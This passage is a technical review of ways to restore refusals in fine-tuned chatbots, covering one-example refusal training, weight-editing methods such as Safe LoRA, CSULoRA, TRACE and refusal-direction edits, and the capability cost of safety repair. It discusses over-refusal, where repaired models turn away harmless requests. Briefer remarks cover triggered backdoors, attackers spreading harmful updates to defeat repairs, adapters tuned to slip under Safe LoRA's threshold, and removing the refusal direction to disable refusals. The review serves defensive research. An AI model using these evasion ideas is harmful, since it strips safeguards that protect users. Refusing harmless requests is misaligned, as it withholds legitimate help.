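The repair also worked against deliberate sabotage. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made almost no difference. In another test, the fine-tuning data included a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair, and Llama still returned to 0%. A Llama with a backdoor answered 92.7% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and the repair lowered this to 0% even though the repair example did not contain the trigger. This is encouraging for owners of third-party adapters, who can't know what trigger to look for.

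Jiawen Zhang and colleagues compared the GPU time of their repair with that of seven other defences, using a Llama 2 7B model that answered 15.4% of harmful requests after SQL training. Their repair added 0.02 GPU-hours, or just over a minute, and lowered the rate to 0%. That time almost certainly excludes the search for the example. The other defences added between 0.04 GPU-hours for Antidote, which left the rate at 10.8%, and 2.45 for STAR-DSS, which also reached 0%.

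At $2 per GPU-hour, even STAR-DSS would cost only about $5, so price is a weak reason to choose one method over another. It matters more that most of the alternatives change the fine-tuning itself or the safety training before it, so they can't help someone whose model is already fine-tuned.

### Why one example might be enough

Jiawen Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the safety gradient, the change to the weights that would make a refusal more probable. For each weight matrix, this gradient is a matrix of the same size. In a 2×2 gradient with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), for example, the second row is half the first, so the matrix has rank 1 and describes a single direction of change.

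If the last entry is 1.1 instead of 1, the rank becomes 2, but the second direction is negligible. The singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, are 5.02 and 0.08, so the first direction accounts for over 99.9% of the sum of their squares.

Real safety gradients were much larger, but their strength was also concentrated in a few directions. The 20 strongest directions, out of thousands, accounted for 86% of the squared strength in Llama 2 and 95% in Qwen. The gradient from a single general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average over the candidate set, with overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Refusals returned when Jiawen Zhang and colleagues added only about 20 of these directions to the weights, without further training.

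They also describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning. Suppose harmful data moved a model's weights 5 units in one direction, and task data moved them 4 units at right angles to it. A refusal gradient that points exactly against the harmful movement can undo all 5 units without affecting the 4 from the task data. If the gradient also pointed partly against the task movement, the repair would remove some of the new skill.

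This account fits the results, but there is little evidence for it. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues don't report measuring the angle between the safety and harmful gradients. Low rank is also less surprising than it sounds, because each word position contributes a matrix of rank 1 to the gradient. An example of 30 words therefore can't produce a rank above 30, whatever its subject. Gradients from ordinary examples would show whether safety gradients are unusual, but the paper's table of gradient strengths includes none.

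*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) argues that models don't have separate safety directions. In the five Llama and Qwen models it tested, safety was highly entangled with the parts of the model used for general learning.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related repair that removes the two strongest directions from a harmful update. The repair restored refusals in four models after short training of the attention matrices. But on Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary changes to the training settings weakened it, and an attacker who spread the update over more directions defeated it.

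These results cast more doubt on the explanation for the repair than on the repair itself. Training on a refusal doesn't require locating safety in the weights first, because the gradient is computed for the particular model being repaired. The routing account of Guo and colleagues could explain the success just as well. If the damaged model still recognises harmful requests, ten updates that make "Sorry" more likely may be enough to repair it.

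### What the one-example tests left out

The harmful requests covered a fairly broad range of topics. They came from HEx-PHI and, for a second score, from another benchmark, AdvBench, which supplied 520. An example refusal about computer security evidently carried over to fraud, adult content and many other topics. But the requests were plainly worded. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and neither did Bianchi and colleagues, who expected experts to find ways around their training. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the repaired models again, so their results don't show whether the repair survives further fine-tuning.

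The most serious gap in the evaluation is over-refusal. The repaired Llama 2 scored within 0.02 points of its previous results on MMLU and MT-Bench, so it did not refuse everything. But these tests contain few harmless requests with alarming words, and Jiawen Zhang and colleagues did not use XSTest or any similar test of whether a model refuses such requests.

In the paper's own experiments, adding the safety directions directly to the weights left many harmful answers at strengths below about 0.8 and made the model refuse ordinary requests at strengths above 1.2. That range is narrow, so an owner who doesn't test for both problems could choose a strength outside it.

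Another worrying result involves an example from Anthropic's data in which the user asks to hear something bad and the chatbot says it doesn't understand. This is hardly a refusal, yet training on it lowered both Llama models to 0%. The models may already have recognised harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them, or they may have learned to deflect any odd request. Only a test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones could rule out the second explanation.

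The wording of the refusal could also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason refused more harmless requests than models trained on the reason alone. Even a neutral stock opening that didn't mention safety had this effect. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that false refusals rose from 63% to 84% as the share of repetitive safety data rose from 0% to 40%.

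The refusal example that worked best for Jiawen Zhang and colleagues consists entirely of stock phrases, and the repaired Llama copied them. When asked for help with a bomb, it declined and told the user to follow safety guidelines. Ten updates may be too few to cause much over-refusal, but a model's owner could reasonably write a refusal that gives a specific reason instead.

Adding harmless prompts is a further precaution, as it is with RLHF and DPO. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains LoRA adapters on refusals of harmful requests and applies a KL penalty only on the harmless prompts.

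### Why a larger study found a weaker repair

*Safety at One Shot* seems to contradict *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, in which supervised LoRA training on 950 examples left every damaged Llama 3.1 8B at 41% to 46%. Both studies used the same chat model, but the repair with more examples did much worse.

| | One-example repair | 950-example repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | An explicit refusal | The less harmful of two answers |
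| Training | 10 passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 passes, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Damage | Harmless data, or up to 1,000 harmful examples | 390 harmful examples, six methods |
| Test | 330 requests, one classifier | 1,900 requests, majority of three judges |
| Llama before any damage | 1.5% | 35% |
| Llama after repair | 0% in nearly every case | 41% to 46% |

Part of the difference is due to measurement, because the two studies report different scores even for untouched models. Llama scored 1.5% in one and 35% in the other, and the same version of Mistral scored 23.6% and 53%. These gaps of about 30 points must come from the requests, the judges or the way the models generated their answers.

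The larger test includes 255 questions about legal, financial and health matters, which chatbots often answer. Those questions may account for some of the gap, but neither study separates the effect of the questions from that of the judges.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured results. Lee and colleagues checked about 91,000 answers to harmful requests for explicit refusals and also scored them with Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on about a tenth of the answers. In most of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard classified it as safe. Lee and colleagues excluded the same Mistral model from their experiments because it explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before any damage.

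Comparing the share of lost safety that each repair recovered is fairer than comparing the final rates. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, damaging Llama with LoRA raised its rate from 35% to 74%, and repairing it with LoRA lowered the rate to 43%. That repair recovered 31 of the 39 points, or about four-fifths, while the one-example repair recovered all of the lost safety. The gap is much smaller than comparing 43% with 0% suggests.

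With 500 preferred answers from Anthropic's comparisons, the four supervised methods lowered the rate by at most 20 points in the Llama versions damaged with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. The test can't explain why they didn't lower it further, because DPO reached 0% on the same test.

Explicit refusals worked best in the repeated ORPO rounds of *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, so the training data clearly matter. The explicit wording is probably the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Those refusals answered the same 390 questions that had caused the damage, while the Safe RLHF and Anthropic pairs used different questions.

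Bianchi and colleagues had already warned against using Anthropic's comparisons as a source of target answers. Anthropic also advises against training chatbots directly on them, and many of the answers are evasive. When one user asks for the best time of day to rob a shop, for example, the chatbot replies that it isn't familiar with the subject. A chatbot trained partly on this data often claimed not to understand harmful requests. It also scored as more harmful than LLaMA trained with 500 refusals, although the two differed in other ways.

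The same sources do contain good examples. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from Anthropic's data and 10,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the best one from each brought Llama to 0%. A random sample of several hundred would also include many poor answers.

How the model was damaged seems to matter less. The one-example repair worked as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100, and the results of the 950-example repair varied by no more than five points across the six methods used to cause the damage.

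Too much training may also have weakened the larger repair, but this is a guess. The model saw 4,750 examples over five passes, compared with ten in the one-example repair. That may be enough to pull the model's answers towards the quality of those in the examples, while ten updates change little beyond the opening of a refusal and leave the rest to the original model. However, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues found that adding more good refusals did not make models less safe, so training for longer probably harms safety only when the example answers are poor.

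Long training can still harm capability. Task scores fell noticeably as Jiawen Zhang and colleagues added refusal examples. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, LoRA repair with Anthropic's answers lowered one Llama model's average capability score from 77.5 to 55.8, largely because the model stopped following instructions about answer format, according to the paper.

One inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Someone could write explicit refusals for the 950 Safe RLHF questions, train the same damaged Llama on them with the same settings, and score it on both tests.

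## Repair by editing the weights instead of training

An owner who still has the aligned original can repair a fine-tuned chatbot by comparing the two sets of weights and correcting the tuned ones, without training it on refusals. Removing the whole adapter would also remove the new skill, so weight-editing methods try to undo only the part of the fine-tuning that weakened safety. They differ mainly in how they find that part.

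### Projecting the adapter with Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced the method that most later papers compare themselves with. Their idea is that the difference between a chat model and its base model shows which way alignment training moved the weights. An adapter update that points somewhere very different is then suspect. For each matrix with an adapter, Safe LoRA has four steps:

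1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For Llama 2, these are the chat model and the base model, and Meta has published both.
2. Project the adapter's update ΔW onto the directions in V, which gives CΔW.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

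Suppose a layer had only two weights, and alignment training had moved them in the direction (1, 0). Fine-tuning then adds the update (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its projection is (0.6, 0), and the similarity is

(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0) / (1 × 0.6) = 0.6

The owner would replace the update with (0.6, 0) if τ were 0.7, but leave it unchanged if τ were 0.5. If the discarded 0.8 component held part of the clinic's medical skill, the chatbot would lose that too.

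The exact projection matrix is C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took 2.2 seconds to compute per layer. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version,

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It took under a hundredth of a second and gave slightly better results.

The faster version also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. For a square matrix, the average scaling factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) change that alignment training made to a single weight. If that change is 0.001, the update shrinks a thousandfold along an average direction. Wherever Safe LoRA applies this scaling, it nearly deletes the adapter unless the update lies along the few strongest directions in V.

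In the best-known result, Llama 2 7B Chat failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, which lowered the rate to 3.0% and left the model with a conversation score of 6.34 on MT-Bench. The original model had scored 3.0% and 6.31. Deleting the adapter would have worked about as well, since training only on harmful answers adds no skill worth keeping.

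In a harder test, the fine-tuning data mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the harmful-response rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, still far above the original model's 34. Without the harmful examples in the data, Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 9.7% to 3.9% and did not reduce the summary score. All these rates come from keyword matching, but GPT-4's harmfulness scores also fell.

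### A threshold that does not transfer

For the summaries, Hsu and colleagues set τ to 0.35, which meant projecting 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. That threshold gives the best balance of safety and summary quality in their plot for the same task, so it was in effect tuned on the test. They projected 18 matrices when harmful examples made up 30% of the data, and 34 when they made up 50%. A clinic that doesn't know how much harmful text is in its notes could not make that adjustment.

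Other groups have had much less success with fixed thresholds. In *NLSR* (2025), Yi, Zheng and colleagues applied Safe LoRA with τ at 0.6 to a Llama 3 8B model tuned on GSM8K math problems and some harmful examples. The harmful-response rate fell only from 53.2% to 45.0%, while math accuracy dropped from 51.0% to 27.2%. They also found that the right threshold depends on how the developer aligned the model. At the same threshold, a model aligned with ORPO had fewer than a fifth as many damaged layers as one aligned with KTO, another preference method.

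### Shrinking the update instead of cutting it

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced the threshold with a gradual correction. A weight matrix turns an input into an output, so they take both the main input directions and the main output directions from V. They then split the adapter's update into four parts: one that lies within both sets of directions, two that lie within only one set, and one that lies outside both. The first part stays whole. Each of the others is multiplied by

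γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the squared size of that part. E_ref is the squared size of the fully aligned part plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. A part that is large compared with the aligned one therefore shrinks the most.

The two-weight example has only one side to consider. The aligned part has a squared size of 0.36 and the rest 0.64, so E_ref is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41 and γ is 0.39. The corrected update is (0.6, 0.31), whereas Safe LoRA would give either (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, 0). Finally, CSULoRA compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank, so the owner gets an ordinary adapter.

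Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared repairs on rank-16 adapters they had trained on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows harmful-response rates on AdvBench and scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. RESTA, an older method, subtracts the weights of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the aligned one, then adds the scaled difference to all the tuned weights.

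| Model version | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | Llama, IFEval | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

At its default threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA repaired Gemma's safety alignment but did not improve Llama's. Lowering the threshold to 0.35, the value that had worked for Hsu and colleagues, left almost every matrix in the adapter unchanged. CSULoRA worked on both models, perhaps more because it corrects every layer than because its correction is soft.

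The harmful-response rates come from keyword matching. The test also leaves out fine-tuning on purely harmless data, because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found the damage from such data too inconsistent to study. The clinic's data is purely harmless, so CSULoRA's effect in its case is still unmeasured.

### Restoring only some layers or weights

Another way to protect the new skill is to leave most of the model unchanged. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the adapter layers that have drifted away from safe behaviour, combining each with the matching layer of a safety-aligned model. In linear merging, each new weight is a weighted average of the two old ones. The method merged 28 adapter layers in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in two Qwen models. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the merged Llama 3.1 was less harmful than the original chat model and solved 78.5% of the problems, which was more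 than before the repair. In the same tests, Safe LoRA came second on task performance but left the models less safe.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restore selected individual weights to their values before fine-tuning. They run 256 harmful prompts through the original and the tuned model and measure the difference between the models' internal responses. The gradient of this difference shows which way each weight should move to reduce it. If that direction is towards the weight's original value, they copy that value back. Copying can damage the new skill, so a rollback step then undoes some of it.

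The tests covered 125 models tuned with QLoRA, one for each combination of five chat models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful data. The average harmful-response rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%. These are strong results for QLoRA, the cheapest kind of fine-tuning. One drawback is that the restored weights are scattered and no longer fit into a small adapter, so the owner probably has to store the repaired chatbot as a full model.

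NLSR, the method of Yi and colleagues, also restores individual weights, which they call neurons, but takes them from a model that is safer than the original. They trained one adapter on a base model by supervised fine-tuning and another by preference training, then extrapolated beyond the second:

W_safer = 1.9 W_preference − 0.9 W_supervised

The method moves weights further in the direction that preference training moved them. For example, a weight that is 1.0 after supervised training and 1.2 after preference training becomes 1.38. The method then identifies the 20% of the adapter's weights that contribute most to safe answers. In the layers where these weights have changed most, it usually copies the safer values into the tuned adapter.

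On the GSM8K model that Safe LoRA had repaired poorly, NLSR lowered the harmful-response rate from 53.2% to 15.4% and raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6%. On another task, transplanting the selected weights lowered the harmful-response rate from 56.6% to 20.4%, while transplanting randomly chosen weights lowered it only to 46.1%. Selecting and transplanting the weights took about three minutes. But the method needs the two alignment adapters, which someone who downloads a finished chat model doesn't have.

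### Repair during quantisation

Many owners compress a chatbot before deploying it by rounding its weights to fewer bits. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses this step to restore refusals. It first fits a simple classifier, or probe, to each layer of the aligned original model. The probe computes a score w·h + b from the layer's output h, and the score is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Fitting the probes takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and they work for any model fine-tuned from the same original.

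Modern quantisation methods learn a few settings per layer, such as the range of values to keep, so that rounding does as little damage as possible. Tan and colleagues learn these settings from 50 harmless and 150 harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any change in the layer's output. For harmful ones, it is

log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

A harmful prompt with a probe score of −1 adds 1.31 to the loss, and one with a score of 2 adds 0.13. Choosing settings that lower the loss therefore pushes harmful requests back to the side of the boundary where the original model had them. This is still a form of training, but it changes only how the program rounds the chatbot's weights and signals.

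With 8-bit weights and signals, Q-realign lowered the harmful-response rate of three models tuned with LoRA on Alpaca data that was one-tenth harmful. The rate fell from 44.2% to 8.7% for Llama 2 7B, from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Safe LoRA lowered the Llama model's rate only to 34.0%. When Llama was fine-tuned on clean Alpaca data instead, its rate was 3.1%, and Q-realign lowered it to 0.8%.

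Tan and colleagues appear to have chosen the share of harmful prompts based on results from the same kind of test. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts raised the rate from 8.7% to 15.8%, so an owner with different data should expect somewhat weaker results.

The repair needs only 7 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the program handles one layer at a time. It took 1.4 hours on a professional card and about 40 minutes on a consumer RTX 4090. People short of memory most commonly use 4-bit weights. With these, the Llama's rate was 13.6% and its MMLU score was 45.4%, about three points lower than before. Compressing the signals to 4 bits as well made the text incoherent.

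### One patch for every model on the same base

The owner of a tuned chatbot could avoid even this work if someone else had already prepared the repair. *TRACE* trains a rank-64 adapter once for each aligned model and adds it to any chatbot fine-tuned from that model. The training alternates between two steps:

1. Switch the adapter off and train all of the model's weights on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary ones. This imitates a fine-tuning that gradually weakens refusals.
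2. Freeze those weights, switch the adapter on, and train it to refuse the harmful requests while still answering the ordinary ones.

The adapter therefore learns to restore refusals in a series of increasingly damaged models. Training on the full series made all of a damaged chatbot's answers safe, compared with 16% for an adapter trained only on the intact model and 9% for one trained only on the most damaged version.

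The table compares ways to repair Llama 3.1 8B after full fine-tuning on task data mixed with 500 harmful examples. The summarization scores measure word overlap with reference summaries, and Llama Guard classified the answers to harmful requests.

| Repair | Summaries, harmful | Summaries, score | GSM8K, harmful | GSM8K, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 47 | 88% | 40 |
| RESTA | 87% | 48 | 79% | 43 |
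| Safe LoRA | 17% | 8 | 8% | 33 |
| One example of refusal | 53% | 47 | 67% | 40 |
| TRACE | 0% | 47 | 0% | 40 |

Safe LoRA removed most of the harmful answers here but also destroyed the model's ability to summarise. The one-example repair did far worse than in the experiments of Jiawen Zhang and colleagues, though the training settings differed.

These figures also depend on the judge. In another test, automatic filters rated at most 10% of an unrepaired model's answers as safe, but a GPT-based judge classified 58% as refusals. The same judge classified 94% to 100% of the TRACE-repaired models' answers as refusals. The repair clearly works, but the damage may have been smaller than the table suggests.

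Adding the finished patch took 0.41 seconds per chatbot, compared with 123 seconds for Safe LoRA and 15 for the one-example repair. Training the patch took about 21 minutes on a machine with eight large GPUs. An owner with one consumer card couldn't train one, because the first step of training updates every weight, but a developer could publish one patch with each chat model. *TRACE* tests only chatbots that had been fully fine-tuned. LoRA usually changes a model less, so the patch may well be stronger than a LoRA-tuned chatbot needs.

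### Writing the refusal direction back

A method from November 2026 edits only one layer. It uses the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the weights is a known way to disable refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do the reverse. They compute the direction r in the aligned original from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and change up to two matrices in the tuned model:

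W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. The matrix Π keeps only the output directions most active on harmful prompts, so the edit should barely change how the model handles harmless requests.

If r is (1, 0), α is 0.1 and a harmful request produces the output (0.6, 0.8), the edited layer produces (0.66, 0.8), assuming Π lets the whole change through. The edit amplifies whatever refusal signal the layer still produces, so if the first number were 0, it would stay 0. The method therefore depends on the fine-tuned model still recognising harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues argue it does.

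Chhabra and colleagues tested medical, legal and financial chatbots, so their study is unusually relevant to clinical use. The rate on harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for a medical Llama 2 and from 20.0% to 5.4% for a medical Gemma 2. Neither model lost accuracy on two medical knowledge tests. The largest drop was for a financial Gemma 2, from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful financial requests, but the rate for a financial Llama 2 fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

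The researchers chose α and the size of Π separately for each model. They also measured how α affects an attack on the medical Llama that appears in their main results, so some of the gain may come from tuning on the test. Some of the harmful prompts used to compute r came from AdvBench, which also supplied the general safety test.

They compared their method with SafeMERGE by counting needless refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SafeMERGE raised the share of refusals by 11 to 19 percentage points, while their method changed it by about one point at most. But they don't report how safe SafeMERGE made the same chatbots, and a stronger edit would cause more refusals.

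### Which chatbots these methods can repair

Most of the methods avoid the cost of training the chatbot again, but each needs other materials.

| Method | What it needs besides the tuned chatbot |
|---|---|
| Safe LoRA and CSULoRA | The aligned original and its unaligned base model |
| SafeMERGE | A safety-aligned model to merge with |
| Weight copying (Yang and colleagues) | The aligned original and 256 harmful prompts |
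| NLSR | 2,000 preference examples, and two alignment adapters trained before the fine-tuning |
| Q-realign | The aligned original, about 1,000 prompts for the probes and 200 for the quantisation |
| TRACE | A patch, which takes the aligned original, 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, and one full-sized training run |
| Refusal direction (Chhabra and colleagues) | The aligned original, a few hundred prompts, and settings chosen for each model |

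A clinic that fine-tuned a well-known chat model can download most of what these methods need. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA are the easiest to try because they need no prompts, and the program can load the two reference models from disk one layer at a time.

A chatbot like Guanaco, which never had an aligned version, has no safety alignment to restore. Shrinking its adapter would only move it back towards a base model that doesn't reliably refuse anything. If the developer of the base model also published an aligned chat version, an owner could try adding the difference between those two models' weights to the chatbot, much as RESTA does. This wasn't tested on a chatbot tuned only for helpfulness in any of the experiments described here, so training on refusals is the safer choice.

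For a third-party model, the owner must first find out which aligned model it came from. This is easy with an adapter, which works only on a particular base, but can be difficult with a full model of uncertain history. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it. A malicious publisher could presumably train a harmful adapter whose similarity stays just above the usual threshold.

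## What safety repair costs in capability and in needless refusals

A repaired chatbot can refuse every harmful request and still be worse at its job, because it has become less accurate or turns away harmless questions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the loss of accuracy, or safety tax, as

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after it)

so a model whose score rises pays nothing.

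*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested safety repair on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Fine-tuning all the model's weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with short refusals cut the harmful-response rate from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model had scored 40.8% before its reasoning training, so the repair removed more accuracy than that training had added. The run took ten minutes on eight large GPUs, so the lost accuracy was by far its main drawback. Training on refusals that contained long chains of reasoning lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests.

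Researchers often plot safety on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after a pass over the safety data. An unrepaired model sits at the upper left, and a good repair moves it to the right without lowering it. To compare methods, researchers keep only the checkpoints on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other checkpoint from the same method beats on both measures. Suppose three checkpoints are 60% safe and 50% accurate, 95% safe and 48% accurate, and 94% safe and 40% accurate. The third is excluded because the second is better on both. An owner can deploy only one checkpoint and must pick it without seeing the final test scores, so a frontier drawn from those scores slightly overstates how well the method would do in practice.

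### Full updates and LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that training LoRA adapters instead of all the weights avoids most of the capability loss from safety training. They used three reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Qwen and Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained them on Huang and colleagues' short refusals, in which the reasoning trace is "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. Full training ran for five passes over the data, while LoRA training ran for ten on half as many GPUs, with rank-1 adapters on only the feed-forward (MLP) matrices.

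Xue and Mirzasoleiman used Llama Guard to judge the safety of answers to 310 StrongREJECT requests. They tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with eight answers per question. Full training made all three models much safer but clearly less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping accuracy close to the original level. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy on the programming tests and the 8-billion one lost a little on AIME, while the 7-billion one improved. A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern. The results are plotted without a table of scores, so the exact changes in accuracy are hard to determine.

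Some of the fully trained models' drop in measured capability came from refusals rather than lost skill. The standard software for the programming tests starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it led the fully trained models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. A refused exercise scores zero, even if the model could have solved it.

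The comparison probably favours LoRA somewhat. LoRA and full fine-tuning both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have lost less accuracy.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest effective adapter, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and capability on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Each feed-forward block in this model widens the hidden state with an "up" and a "gate" matrix and narrows it again with a "down" matrix. Adapters on the up matrices alone matched adapters on all three, and did better on the programming tests. Restricting them to 16 middle layers out of 48 did not hurt results on AIME or GPQA but slightly hurt those on programming. Using 16 early or late layers instead gave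 worse results.

Training can also be too weak to repair anything. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, used QLoRA to train s1.1-7B on the same refusals, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and rank 16. The model kept its reasoning accuracy (58.0%, against 57.8% before), but its average share of safe answers stayed at 38.3%. Its scores on all three tests in that average matched the unrepaired model's to the decimal, so either the adapter had hardly any effect or something went wrong in the test.

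With the same QLoRA settings, Xie and colleagues got 98.7% safe answers and 59.2% accuracy when the model first rewrote the refusals in its own words. Rewriting also reduced the loss of accuracy under full training, where accuracy fell to 48.7% instead of 18.5%. They argue that text unlike the model's own lowers accuracy because it pulls the model away from its usual way of writing. Rewriting takes only the time needed to generate about 1,000 short texts, so it is easy to add to a repair.

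### Why a small change might spare other skills

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result using stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions a weight change spans. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 3, 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 3, while 3, 1 and 1 give only 1.2, because one direction dominates. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the changes that full safety training made to most weight matrices had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. If refusal needs only one or a few directions, as earlier research suggests, most of that change did nothing for safety but could still disturb reasoning.

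They work this out for a simple linear model that already has one skill and then learns another, such as refusing. The two skills use input directions at right angles to each other, and the training data for each contain a little noise in all other directions. When full training runs to the end on the new task alone, it sets the weights for every noisy direction to zero, which erases the old skill. LoRA can change only r directions. It uses as many as it needs for the new task and spends any left over on erasing the strongest directions of the old one. If r is at least as large as the number of directions the new task needs, r_new, then

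loss on the old skill ≤ C × (r − r_new)/D + a small term

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D is the stable rank of the old skill. Suppose refusing takes one direction and the adapter has rank 4, leaving three directions unused. The bound is then 3% of C if D is 100, but 60% of C if D is 5. An oversized adapter therefore does little damage to a complex skill but can do a lot to a simple one.

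The argument assumes that training runs until nothing more can change, whereas a real repair stops after a few passes. Nobody has measured D for reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call it plausibly high because reasoning is complex, and they tested the idea on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a small ordinary chat model whose main skill they consider simpler. They trained it to refuse harmful requests and measured its other abilities with three short language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability.

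### The conflicting result for ordinary chat models

This would be a problem for the clinic, which uses an ordinary chatbot, but Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA refusal training barely reduced capability in such models. They trained chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers from GPT-4. For DPO, they paired each safe answer with an unsafe one. Some of the full-training runs also included 12,000 ordinary examples. The table shows harmful-response rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests that the models had not trained on.

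| Training | Llama, harmful | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MT-Bench | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, MMLU | Mistral, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 7.43 | 56.7% | 56.8% | 6.55 |
| SFT, full | 0.1% | 9.3% | 6.06 | 0% | 6.3% | 3.08 |
| SFT, full, with ordinary data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 7.10 | 29.4% | 55.5% | 5.83 |
| SFT, LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 7.31 | 7.2% | 53.4% | 6.20 |
| DPO, full | 6.5% | 11.8% | 7.37 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.04 |
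| DPO, LoRA | 11.2% | 54.4% | 7.58 | 40.0% | 55.1% | 6.53 |

Supervised training with LoRA lowered Llama's MMLU score by one point and Mistral's by about three and a half. Qwen lost one point on MMLU and one on a mathematics test, while its harmful-response rate fell from 40.1% to 7.8%. DPO with LoRA reduced capability even less but left far more harmful answers. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found a larger capability loss from DPO, 7.9 points for Llama, at three times the learning rate.

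The MMLU scores of 9.3% and 0.2% after full training mean that the models mostly stopped naming an option. Catastrophic forgetting alone would not explain scores this low, because a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Llama's score rose to 63.4% when ordinary data was included in the mix, which also suggests that the score depends heavily on answer format.

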